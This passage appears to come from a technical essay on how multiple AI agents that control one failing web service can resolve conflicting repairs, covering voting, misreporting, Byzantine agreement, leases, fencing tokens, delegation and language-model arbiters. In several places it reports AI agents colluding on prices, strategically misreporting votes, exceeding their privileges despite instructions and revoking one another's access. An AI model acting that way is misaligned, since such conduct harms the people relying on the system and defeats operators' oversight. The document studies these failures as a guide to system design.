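Turning the rankings into scores doesn't help either. The patent application includes a method that divides a fixed number of points among each agent's choices at even intervals. With 12 points per agent, the last choice gets 2, the middle one 4 and the first 6, and all the repairs tie at 12.

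No rule can pick a winner here if it treats all agents alike, treats all repairs alike and uses no randomness. Suppose the switch is renamed "restart", the restart "roll back" and the rollback "switch". The availability agent now has the release agent's old ranking, the release agent has the security agent's and the security agent has the availability agent's. The set of three rankings is unchanged, so a rule that treats agents alike must give the same winner as before. But a rule that treats repairs alike must change the winner to match the new names, and every repair's name has changed, so no repair can meet both requirements.

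Such cycles aren't especially common. If three agents ranked three repairs at random, their first choices would all differ in 22% of cases, but the pairwise votes would form a cycle in only 5.6%, so pairwise voting would resolve three quarters of the ties. Real agents don't rank at random, though, and operators who give each agent a different goal may build a cycle into the system without noticing.

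### Tie-breaks and the order of votes

When a vote produces no winner, the patent application allows the coordinator to break the tie arbitrarily, by alphabetical order, time of submission or chance. Alphabetical order would choose the restart, while time of submission would choose the fastest agent's repair. Giving the availability agent a casting vote would choose the switch, but that amounts to a fixed ranking. The operators would do better to pick a tie-break relevant to the problem, such as preferring the repair that is easiest to undo.

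Another common procedure is to vote on two repairs first and then put the winner against the remaining one. It always produces a result, but in a cycle the order of the votes determines which:

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch against restart | Switch | Switch against roll back | Roll back |
| Restart against roll back | Restart | Restart against switch | Switch |
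| Roll back against switch | Roll back | Roll back against restart | Restart |

The repair that enters the vote last always wins. An arbiter that adds proposals to the agenda as they arrive would therefore favour the slowest agent, and its log would show only two clear majorities, with no sign of this bias.

A cycle can also cause a livelock if the arbiter keeps holding votes. Suppose it lets an agent challenge the current repair at any time and replaces that repair whenever a majority prefers the alternative. The service begins a switch, and two agents vote to replace it with a rollback. Two then vote to replace the rollback with a restart, and two vote to replace the restart with a switch. Every decision has majority support, but no repair finishes. AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues' patent application describes a coordinator that checks continually for new proposals and holds another vote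 when it finds one, so the danger isn't limited to this example. The arbiter can prevent the livelock by refusing to hold a new vote until the current repair has finished or failed. Corybantic's practice of counting the cost of change also helps, because that cost is high when a rollback is half finished.

Requiring unanimity would stop the cycle only because no repair beats another by three votes to none. The system would then take its default action, and a single agent that always dissented could block every repair.

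### How an agent gains by misreporting

Suppose the arbiter first holds a vote between the restart and the rollback, then one between the winner and the switch. If all three agents vote honestly, the restart wins the first vote and the switch, which is the release agent's last choice, wins the second.

The release agent can get a better result by voting for the rollback over the restart, even though the restart is its first choice. The rollback then wins the first vote by two to one, with the support of the release and security agents. It also beats the switch by two to one, this time with every agent voting honestly. The release agent therefore gets its second choice instead of its last. The availability agent now gets its last choice, and it can't reverse the result by changing its vote, because the other two outvote it both times.

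When agents divide points among the repairs, they gain by exaggerating. Suppose each has ten points and honestly divides them as follows:

| Agent | Switch | Restart | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability agent | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Release agent | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Security agent | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **11** | **9** |

The restart wins. If the availability agent puts all ten points on the switch, the totals become 15, 7 and 8, and the switch wins. If all three agents put all their points on their own favourites, each repair gets ten points and the vote returns to the original tie.

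A better voting rule can't completely remove the incentive to misreport preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting. The theorem doesn't show how often misreporting helps. To benefit from it, the release agent needs to know how the others will vote, so secret ballots make misreporting harder. Secret ballots work less well among AI agents than among people, because an agent can often guess the preferences of another that runs on the same model and has a well-known task.

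Two of three agents can also control every result by voting together. Anthropic found that agents quickly coordinated in a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Agents voting on repairs may lack the sellers' shared interest in high prices, but the result suggests that keeping agents from talking to one another may not keep them from coordinating their votes.

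### When the majority is wrong

Voting has a better reputation for correcting errors than for reconciling different aims. Suppose that the three agents now have the same aim, to find the repair that will end the failure, and that each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. The total is

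3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each of three agents is wrong with probability *p* = 10%, the majority is wrong 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8% of the time, so three fairly reliable agents make a much more reliable group. When *p* is above one half, the group is less reliable than a single agent. For example, if each agent is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

With three repairs to choose from, only some of the 2.8% of cases end in a wrong majority. When two agents are wrong, they may pick different wrong repairs, which leaves a three-way split. If they choose between the two wrong repairs at random, this happens half the time. The group then picks a wrong repair in about 1.45% of cases and fails to reach a majority in 1.35%, and the arbiter can treat that split as a warning.

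All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that in half the cases the three agents judge as one, perhaps because they share a misconception about the error message, and in the other half they judge independently. The majority is then wrong in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of cases. More voters barely improve on this:

| Share of cases in which all agents judge as one | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
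|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Half | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If controllers share the same judgement in half the cases, adding more of them cannot bring the error rate of the vote below 5%. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because when all the controllers make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to warn of it.

### Evidence on shared errors

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This approach assumes that the programs fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independent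 errors would explain. Programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

Language models have more in common than those students did. They learn from overlapping text, often by similar methods, and some are modified versions of others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, random errors would match one third of the time, but the models' errors matched substantially more often. When two related Llama models from Meta, one with image processing added, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

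Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors, but perhaps not by much. In the largest of the study's three datasets, with 349 models, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with about 8. In a second dataset of 71 models, the difference for a shared developer was only about 2 points. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors. Operators who replace three mediocre models with three excellent ones will see fewer errors, but all three models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

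*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. On the questions they got wrong, models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 independent voters were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

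Colombian law is a narrow subject, and many models may have learnt it from the same few texts, so the figures for server failures could be better or worse. Picking the best single model is also easier when a test with known answers has already identified it. Operators who don't know which agent is best may still prefer a vote to picking an agent at random, but they can't treat 15 votes for one repair as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

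Anthropic's experiments suggest that agents make the same choices even when there is no right answer. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their code branch, several agents in a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects had similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be versions of Claude. The three repair agents have different tasks, which should make their votes more independent, but they would all read the same error log about the same failure.

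### Evidence that only one voter has

Giving the voters different evidence can make their errors less alike. The availability agent could test the service from outside, the release agent could compare it with test machines and the security agent could read the logs. But the facts that point to the right repair may then be scattered among the agents.

Suppose all three agents know that the errors began minutes after the new release, which is a reason to roll back. Only the availability agent knows that the database was still starting when the service came up. Only the release agent knows that the same version runs without errors on the test machines. Only the security agent knows that the new version has changed the format of customer records, so the old version can't read them. No single one of these facts outweighs the shared evidence, so each agent votes to roll back, although an agent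 that knew all three would order a restart.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices between two options, in matters such as hiring, investment and buying property. The evidence that all members shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only one member knew favoured the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of most models gave the better option a majority in only 17% to 36% of episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

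Four voters who each tossed a coin would give the better option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Most of the models therefore did little or no better than groups that ignored the evidence. The scenarios are deliberately misleading, so these rates don't apply to ordinary decisions, in which the shared evidence usually favors the better option. But they do show that discussion before a vote doesn't reliably bring out what only one agent knows. The operators could require each agent to submit its facts before anyone proposes a repair, which would at least stop an early consensus from discouraging a dissenter.

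Pooling facts makes the group more dependent on honest reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that simply making agents more sceptical or more trusting would fix one of these two failures and worsen the other. An agent has to believe a lone colleague who has a decisive fact but disbelieve a lone colleague who is lying.

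### Who counts the votes

A vote tolerates a silent agent well if the rules don't require every agent to respond. If each of three agents independently fails to respond 1% of the time, an arbiter that waits for all three votes will get stuck 3% of the time. An arbiter that sets a deadline and needs only two votes will have too few 0.03% of the time. However, two votes can tie, so it will need its tie-break more often.

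Adding more voting agents doesn't protect against a failure of the arbiter that counts their votes. In Athens, every proposal and vote goes through one coordinator. If it crashes, the agents can still vote, but their votes have no effect. If a fault or an attacker makes it miscount, it can order any repair and report that the majority chose it. Lembke, Ravi and colleagues note in *RoSCo* that many software-defined networks end up with a centralised controller of this kind, which is a single point of failure and a single target for attack.

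The operators can run backup copies of the counter, or they can remove it and let the agents count the votes themselves. Each agent would then send its vote to all the others and work out the result. This is easy while all the agents are honest. A dishonest agent, however, can send the availability agent a vote for the switch and the release agent a vote for the restart. Those two agents would then count different votes and might announce different winners.

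Comparing notes doesn't solve the problem for three agents if their messages are unsigned. An agent knows who sent it a message, but it can't prove to anyone else what the message contained. Suppose the availability agent hears "switch" from the security agent, while the release agent claims to have heard "restart". Honest agents must all record the same vote for the security agent, and if the security agent is honest, it must be the vote it actually sent. The argument that this is impossible has three steps:

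1. The release agent may be lying about what it heard. In that case the security agent is honest, so the availability agent has to record "switch".
2. The release agent, if it is honest, faces the mirror image. It heard "restart" and is told "switch". The availability agent may be the liar, so the release agent has to record "restart".
3. But perhaps the security agent is the liar and sent the two different messages. Then the other two are honest, follow these rules and record different votes.

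Neither honest agent can tell which of these situations it is in, so no rule works in all of them. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a dishonest agent can keep its lies consistent.

A fourth agent solves the problem. When the security agent sends its vote, each of the three recipients forwards the vote it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If the security agent lied, the recipients are all honest and end up with the same three values, so they record the same result. (If all three values differ, they record an agreed default.) If one of the recipients is lying instead, each honest recipient still has the true vote twice, once from the security agent and once from the other honest recipient, so the false report can't change the majority.

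Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may send false messages. Tolerating one faulty member therefore takes four members, tolerating two takes seven and tolerating three takes ten. This protection also requires more messages. With four members, each vote takes three messages to send and six to compare, so the four votes take 36 messages, compared with four when a trusted counter collects the votes.

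Fewer agents are required if they sign their messages and nobody can forge another agent's signature. The release agent can then show the availability agent the signed "restart" message, which proves that the security agent sent them contradictory messages. Three agents are enough to tolerate one liar, provided that messages arrive within a known time.

This kind of agreement ensures only that the honest agents count the same votes. A dishonest agent still has a vote, which decides the repair when the honest agents are evenly split. The bound also limits the total number of faulty agents, whatever the cause. If all four agents run on the same model and a false line in the error log misleads them all, they will agree on the wrong repair.

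If each agent could command the router alone, a single liar could ignore the vote and move the traffic. The router should wait until two of the four agents send it the same command, since at least one of them must be honest if there is only one liar. The vote then depends on a small counter inside the router, but customers already lose the service if the router fails.

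## Giving one controller the authority to decide

Operators can let one controller decide and have the system refuse commands from all the others. This avoids a vote, which takes time and needs several working controllers. The other controllers must wait until authority passes to one of them, whereas in a fixed ranking the next controller takes over whenever the top-ranked one sends no commands. The method of transferring authority therefore matters a great deal.

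In the simplest arrangement, each resource has a permanent owner. The operators of the web service might make the release agent the owner of the installed version and the availability agent the owner of the router. The security agent can then request a rollback but can't order one. This prevents two agents from sending contradictory commands to the same device, but the conflict over the three repairs remains, because the release agent can begin a restart while the availability agent begins a switch. To prevent that, the operators have to treat the whole repair as one resource with one owner. The service will then always get the repair that owner is set to prefer, and if the owner crashes, no other agent may repair the service.

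### Leases and stale commands

A lease allows authority to move from one controller to another. The holder may command the resource for a fixed term and loses that right unless it renews the lease in time. According to emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the paper that introduced the method, leases originally protected copies of files. A computer that fetched a file was guaranteed that nobody would change the file during the term without that computer's approval.

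If the release agent crashes while it holds a ten-minute lease on the deployment lock, another agent can have the lock within ten minutes. However, the program that grants the leases can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one, and a slow one may come back:

1. At noon the release agent obtains a ten-minute lease on the deployment lock.
2. At 12:09 it checks that the lease is still valid and prepares to restart the service. The company that runs its language model is overloaded, so the agent's next step takes five minutes.
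3. At 12:10 the lease expires. At 12:11 the security agent obtains the lock and starts a rollback.
4. At 12:14 the release agent resumes and orders the restart, because its process model still shows the lock as its own. The servers come up with a mix of old and new files.

Kleppmann (2016) describes the same sequence for ordinary programs, which can pause for minutes while they free memory. Checking the lease just before sending the command doesn't help, because the pause can come between the check and the command. The network can also delay the command after the agent has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

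The remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service attaches to each grant and increases every time. The holder sends its number with every command. The resource records the highest number it has accepted and rejects any command with a lower one. If the release agent's lease is numbered 33 and the security agent's is numbered 34, the servers reject the release agent's late restart because they have already accepted a command numbered 34. etcd, a program that groups of computers use to coordinate, includes a small demonstration of the fault and this remedy.

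The remedy can still fail, especially when agents are slow. If the security agent has taken the lock but is still reading logs at 12:14, the servers have not yet received number 34 and will accept the restart, so the agent should send them its number before it does anything else. Refusing new commands also doesn't stop one already running. If the release agent had started a 20-minute rollback at 12:09, it would continue long after the lease had expired, unless the operators had split it into steps that each carry the number. A server's ordinary command line doesn't check numbers, so agents must again use only named operations that do.

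Only some locks need this protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. If a lock fails and two agents run the same security scan, one scan is wasted, but if they both change the installed version at once, they may break the service.

### The DynamoDB outage

In October 2025, a stale command contributed to a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automatic management of DNS records, which translate a service's name into the addresses of its machines. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of these records. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan for them. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate locations, each looking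 for new plans and applying them.

The failure occurred in Northern Virginia late on 19 October, Pacific time:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then began to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the first reached the record for DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
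4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and so emptied the record.

Programs that looked up the address could no longer connect to the database. The deletion also prevented any of the three Enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to restore the record by hand. DynamoDB recovered after just under three hours, but problems in other services continued until the next afternoon.

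Like the release agent at 12:09, the first Enactor checked only once, at the start, and the result was out of date by the time it applied its plan. Each update was a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a record half changed, but one could still replace a new plan with an old one. The plans already had an order, so comparing them at each write would probably have stopped the old plan. AWS switched off this automation worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before switching it back on.

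The outage then exposed a different weakness of leases. The programs that manage AWS's physical servers hold a lease on each server and renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the programs had to renew so many leases that their attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for ending this livelock. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the programs, and after about three hours all the servers had leases again.

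The operators of the web service could create a similar dependency without noticing. If the lock service stores its leases in the database that the web service uses, a failure of that database will prevent every agent from getting the lock it needs for the repair.

### Electing a leader

A lock service on one machine is also a single point of failure. If it is up 99% of the time, it is down for about 88 hours a year. Operators can reduce this downtime by running several copies, called replicas, and letting them elect one as leader. napolitain's *Distributed Locking (Leases, Fencing Tokens, and When Not to Use It)* describes a procedure in which the leader holds a lease and keeps renewing it while the other replicas stay idle. If the leader stops renewing the lease, the others elect a new leader.

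With three replicas, a leader needs two votes. Each replica votes only once per election, and any two majorities share at least one member, so two replicas can't both win. If a network fault cuts off one replica, the other two can still elect a leader, but the isolated one can't elect itself. If all three stand for election at once and vote for themselves, nobody wins, so each waits a random time before trying again.

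A leader that loses contact with the other controllers may keep acting as leader after they have replaced it. *Distributed Lock Manager* calls two simultaneous lock holders a "split brain" and combines replicas with leases and fencing tokens to prevent the damage they could do. The election number can serve as the token, so that resources reject the old leader's commands.

The system has no leader when at least two of the three replicas are down. If each is down with probability *p* = 1%, independently of the others, the chance of this is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.0298%, or about 2.6 hours a year. The same formula gives the chance of a wrong majority among three voters.

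| Replicas | Needed for a decision | Time without a decision per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 174 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 5 minutes |

Two replicas are worse than one, because both must be working to form a majority. The figures also leave out the time it takes to hand over to a new leader. If the leader fails once a week and its lease lasts ten minutes, the system could spend up to 520 minutes a year, or nearly nine hours, waiting for leases to expire. A 30-second lease reduces this to 26 minutes, but AI agents would again need a helper program to renew a lease that short.

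Replicas that rely on accurate clocks can grant the same lock twice if a clock is wrong. Kleppmann shows this for Redlock, a locking method that uses five servers. One program gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so C treats the lock as expired, and a second program gets it from C, D and E. Both programs now have a majority. Kleppmann recommends consensus algorithms such as Raft and Paxos instead, in which a wrong clock can delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones. Redlock's inventor published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann granted that it made some good points but kept his conclusion.

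An election is suitable only when it doesn't matter who wins. If the three repair agents elected one of themselves, the winner might be whichever agent became a candidate first, and the service would get the repair that agent selects. The operators should instead run three copies of one arbiter, which all apply the same rule.

### Faults that replicas share or fail to notice

The idle replicas take over when the leader stops renewing its lease. A leader that runs properly but gives wrong commands keeps renewing its lease, so the others never replace it. AWS's customer support site failed in a similar way during the outage. It had moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the account information system if that system did not respond successfully. But the system responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

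Replicas don't protect against a shared defect either. Suppose a tenth of each replica's downtime comes from a cause that disables all three, such as a security certificate that expires everywhere at the same moment. This shared downtime is 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours, and it raises the total from 2.6 hours to about 11. Adding replicas can't bring the total below 8.8 hours. Amazon's three Enactors shared a design defect of this kind. They could tolerate the crash of any one Enactor, but they all relied on the same early check, and the fault arose only because more than one was running.

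Copies of an AI agent may share errors of judgement as well as faults in their software. When Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best as a group if they cooperate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

A separate check on the leader's commands can catch some of these errors. In the DynamoDB case, a rule that a main address must never be empty would have been enough, regardless of why the record was about to become empty.

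### Authority delegated down a tree

A single leader has to decide everything, even matters that concern only one agent. Operators can instead keep overall authority and delegate parts of it to agents, which can then delegate some of what they receive. *Participatory Networking* (Ferguson, Guha and colleagues, 2013) describes PANE, a system of this kind that lets users and their programs change the settings of a shared computer network.

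Each grant of authority in PANE is a "share", which specifies who may use it, which requests they may make and which traffic they may affect. The holder can create sub-shares for others, but a sub-share can't cover more traffic or allow more than the share it came from. If a share allows its holder to block traffic for up to 300 seconds, no sub-share can allow a longer block. The holder has to repeat the request to keep the block in place after that.

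When a request arrives, PANE checks that the share permits it and that the network can carry it out. Requests from different shares may still conflict, so every node of the tree has three rules:

- one for requests within the same share
- one for requests from sibling shares
- one for requests from a parent and its child

For blocking and allowing traffic, Ferguson and colleagues let the child override the parent when the two conflict, and let "deny" override "allow" in the other two kinds of conflict. If the network's administrators allow all web traffic and a user with a sub-share blocks it to their own computer, the user's block takes effect. A parent should therefore not delegate a decision that it needs to control, but the child can act only within the limits that the parent set, and its request often concerns a more specific case.

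Delegation of this kind can be useful. In one test, attack traffic cut the speed of a transfer between two computers from 24 megabits per second to 5. Blocking the traffic with the victim's own firewall raised the speed only to 8, because the traffic still crossed the network. PANE let a program on the victim's computer tell the network to block the traffic near its source, which restored the full speed. Tests like this one measure performance, so they provide little evidence about how well the conflict rules work among rivals.

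The rule that "deny" beats "allow" can't choose between a restart and a rollback, so the web service would need other rules. Suppose the release and security agents share a software branch, where the security agent wins, and the availability agent has a traffic branch, which beats the software branch at the root. The security agent's rollback then beats the release agent's restart, and the availability agent's switch beats the rollback. A fixed ranking of availability, then security, then release would give the same result, but the tree also limits what each agent can command and allows a different kind of rule in each branch.

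PANE usually rejects a request it can't grant instead of making the user wait. A user can still be starved, because every request may fail if others keep changing the network after the user checks it and before the request arrives. PANE therefore offers a partial mode, in which a user who asks for 30 megabits per second when only 20 are available gets 20. Partial grants work for bandwidth but not for rollbacks, because a half-finished rollback is worse than none.

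In PANE, all requests pass through one central controller. Ferguson and colleagues suggested running it on several servers, but left the design for later. If the controller fails completely, the network carries traffic without guarantees, as it would without PANE, but a failing web service has no equally acceptable default.

### Two authorities at Überlingen

Giving one controller authority also requires everyone to agree on who has it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks other aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is about 35 seconds away. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew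 is told to climb and the other to descend.

The German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and the American aviation regulator, in FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, reconstruct the final minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 35 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
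| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority for avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's operator had trained its crews to put TCAS first. The FAA notes that each crew was following its own procedures.

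Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both crews had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

The controller could not have known he was contradicting TCAS, because the system didn't transmit its orders to the ground. He was also working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts. The BFU blamed the way the air navigation company organised its night shifts, as well as international rules on TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory.

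A rule that put TCAS first already existed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for aviation. In a letter to its member states after the accident, ICAO (2002) pointed out that its 1997 training objectives told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with air traffic control. But not every operations manual included this guidance. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 followed the same pattern, in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and a crew manoeuvred against the TCAS order.

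The revised rule, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), requires pilots to follow a TCAS order at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as they can and return to the controller's instructions when the conflict is over. Separate rules forbid controllers to change the aircraft's path until then. Authority therefore passes to TCAS during the encounter and then returns to the controller. Under the rule, warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground outrank TCAS, and pilots may disregard an order that would endanger the aircraft.

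Preferring TCAS makes sense because it coordinates the orders it gives the two aircraft, whereas an air traffic controller may issue an instruction without knowing about either order. The BFU also recommended that TCAS automatically send its orders to the ground, which would let controllers see when they had lost authority.

AI agents with different owners could easily repeat the crews' mistake. The availability agent's instructions might give the final decision to whoever holds the repair lease, while the security agent's instructions give it to an intrusion alarm. Both agents could then follow their instructions while one moves customers to the standby site and the other shuts that site down. The order of authority should be stored in one place, and the software that passes on commands should apply it.

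### Authority in a prompt and authority in software

Operators often establish authority among AI agents just by describing it in the prompt, the agents' written instructions. Anthropic tried this with groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In one version of the prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. In a second, it specified the types of team, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. In a third, it named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

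The prompts made little difference. All three versions produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. The choice of model had more effect on how the agents worked together. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but left most of them unmerged, while newer models merged most of theirs. Many of the newer models did so because their agents rarely edited one another's files, which avoids conflicts much as permanent ownership does. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while its agents also did a good deal of work on the same files.

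Anthropic found that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction, so the agents may have carried out their chief executive's assignments faithfully and still built a bad game. Anthropic also averaged its merging figures over the three prompts, so they don't show whether a chief executive reduced conflicts over code. The experiment is a reason not to expect much from a title alone, but it doesn't measure how strictly agents obey the agent that holds it.

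In Xie and colleagues' experiments on contested resources, an instruction not to affect other tasks didn't reliably stop agents that had the privileges to do so. PANE doesn't require users to be trustworthy, because the controller rejects any request that exceeds their share. In principle, permissions can block an action that an agent attempts despite its prompt, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly on the same agents and tasks.

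Permissions have limits too. Ferguson and colleagues warn that users might combine several permitted requests to do harm, and that their prototype had no defence against a user who flooded it with requests. An agent with administrator rights can also rewrite the permissions. Agents in Anthropic's migration experiment did this when they revoked one another's access, so operators must store the permissions where no agent can change them. A permission can stop the release agent from restarting a server during someone else's rollback, but it can't make the agent hand over its test results or do the work the leader assigned it, so operators still depend on the prompt for that.

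## Using a language model as the arbiter

Operators can also let a separate language model, one that has not proposed a repair, make the final decision. For the web service, its input would contain the three proposed repairs, each agent's reasons, the latest readings from the monitoring system and the operators' policy, such as "restore service first, but never run code that has leaked customer data". It would return the name of one repair, or "no decision", with a short explanation. The arbitrating model in *S5-SHB Agent* receives similar input for a smart home: two contradictory commands, sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.

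Designers want a language model as the arbiter because it can weigh cases that no rule covers. In the example where each agent knew one of three facts in favour of a restart, they all voted to roll back. A fixed ranking would ignore those facts too, and probably nobody would have written a rule for that combination. A language model that receives all three reports can order the restart. Operators can also change the model's policy by editing a paragraph of text.

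A language model is less predictable as an arbiter than a fixed ranking, because its answer may depend on the wording or order of the controllers' proposals. Running several copies of the arbiter doesn't protect against a misjudgement that all the copies share.

### A contest over generators and batteries

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) compares a mediating model with two alternatives on a simulated power network. Two AI agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, competed for control of two diesel generators and two batteries. The cost agent was meant to find the cheapest supply. Grid electricity was expensive in the hour the researchers chose, so this agent proposed running both generators at full power and discharging the batteries. The resilience agent was meant to keep reserves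 for an emergency, so it proposed leaving the generators off and charging the batteries. The researchers set the batteries to half full at the start of the hour because the resilience agent would otherwise have filled them by then.

The agents tried to settle the conflict in three ways:

- **Negotiation.** The two agents exchange offers directly.
- **Mediation.** A third language model collects the proposals and suggests compromises, giving more weight to an agent that cooperates.
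- **Fixed procedure.** A program calculates a weighted average of the proposals, the agents respond with new ones, and the program repeats this for up to ten rounds. If they still disagree, its last average takes effect.

The fixed procedure is a form of command fusion. If the agents' current proposals are *x*₁ and *x*₂ and their weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the average is

*c* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

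Both weights are 1 in the first round. After that, an agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the previous average, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that average. An agent that halves the distance therefore doubles its weight.

Poudel and colleagues print a sample exchange that shows the effect. The figures below are in kilowatts, and a negative figure means a battery is charging. The last row gives the calculated result if the resilience agent did not change its proposal.

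| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Battery 1 | Battery 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's opening proposal | 300 | 300 | 150 | 187.5 |
| Resilience agent's opening proposal | 0 | 0 | −150 | −187.5 |
| First average | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost agent's second proposal | 168 | 168 | 150 | 165 |
| Next average | 99 | 99 | 26 | 20 |

The cost agent's first proposal was √(150² + 150² + 150² + 187.5²) ≈ 320 from the first average, and its second was about 224 away, so its weight rises to 320/224 ≈ 1.43. The second proposal cut much of the diesel power but hardly any of the battery power, and the extra weight moves the batteries from idle to discharging.

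Agents gain nothing from being flexible when they contest only one quantity. Suppose the cost agent opens at +300 kilowatts for a single battery and the resilience agent at −300, so the first average is 0. If they then offer +100 and −200, their weights are 3 and 1.5, and the new average is (3 × 100 − 1.5 × 200) / 4.5 = 0. Each agent's extra weight cancels its concession, so the average stays at the midpoint until one of them reaches or crosses it. An agent gains from flexibility only when it can trade something it values less for something it values more.

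The researchers ran 20 trials and described the course of one trial for each method. They also scored the final settings from each agent's point of view, from 0 for the worst possible result for that agent to 1 for the best.

| Method | Rounds in the trial shown | Cost agent's average score | Resilience agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 9 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
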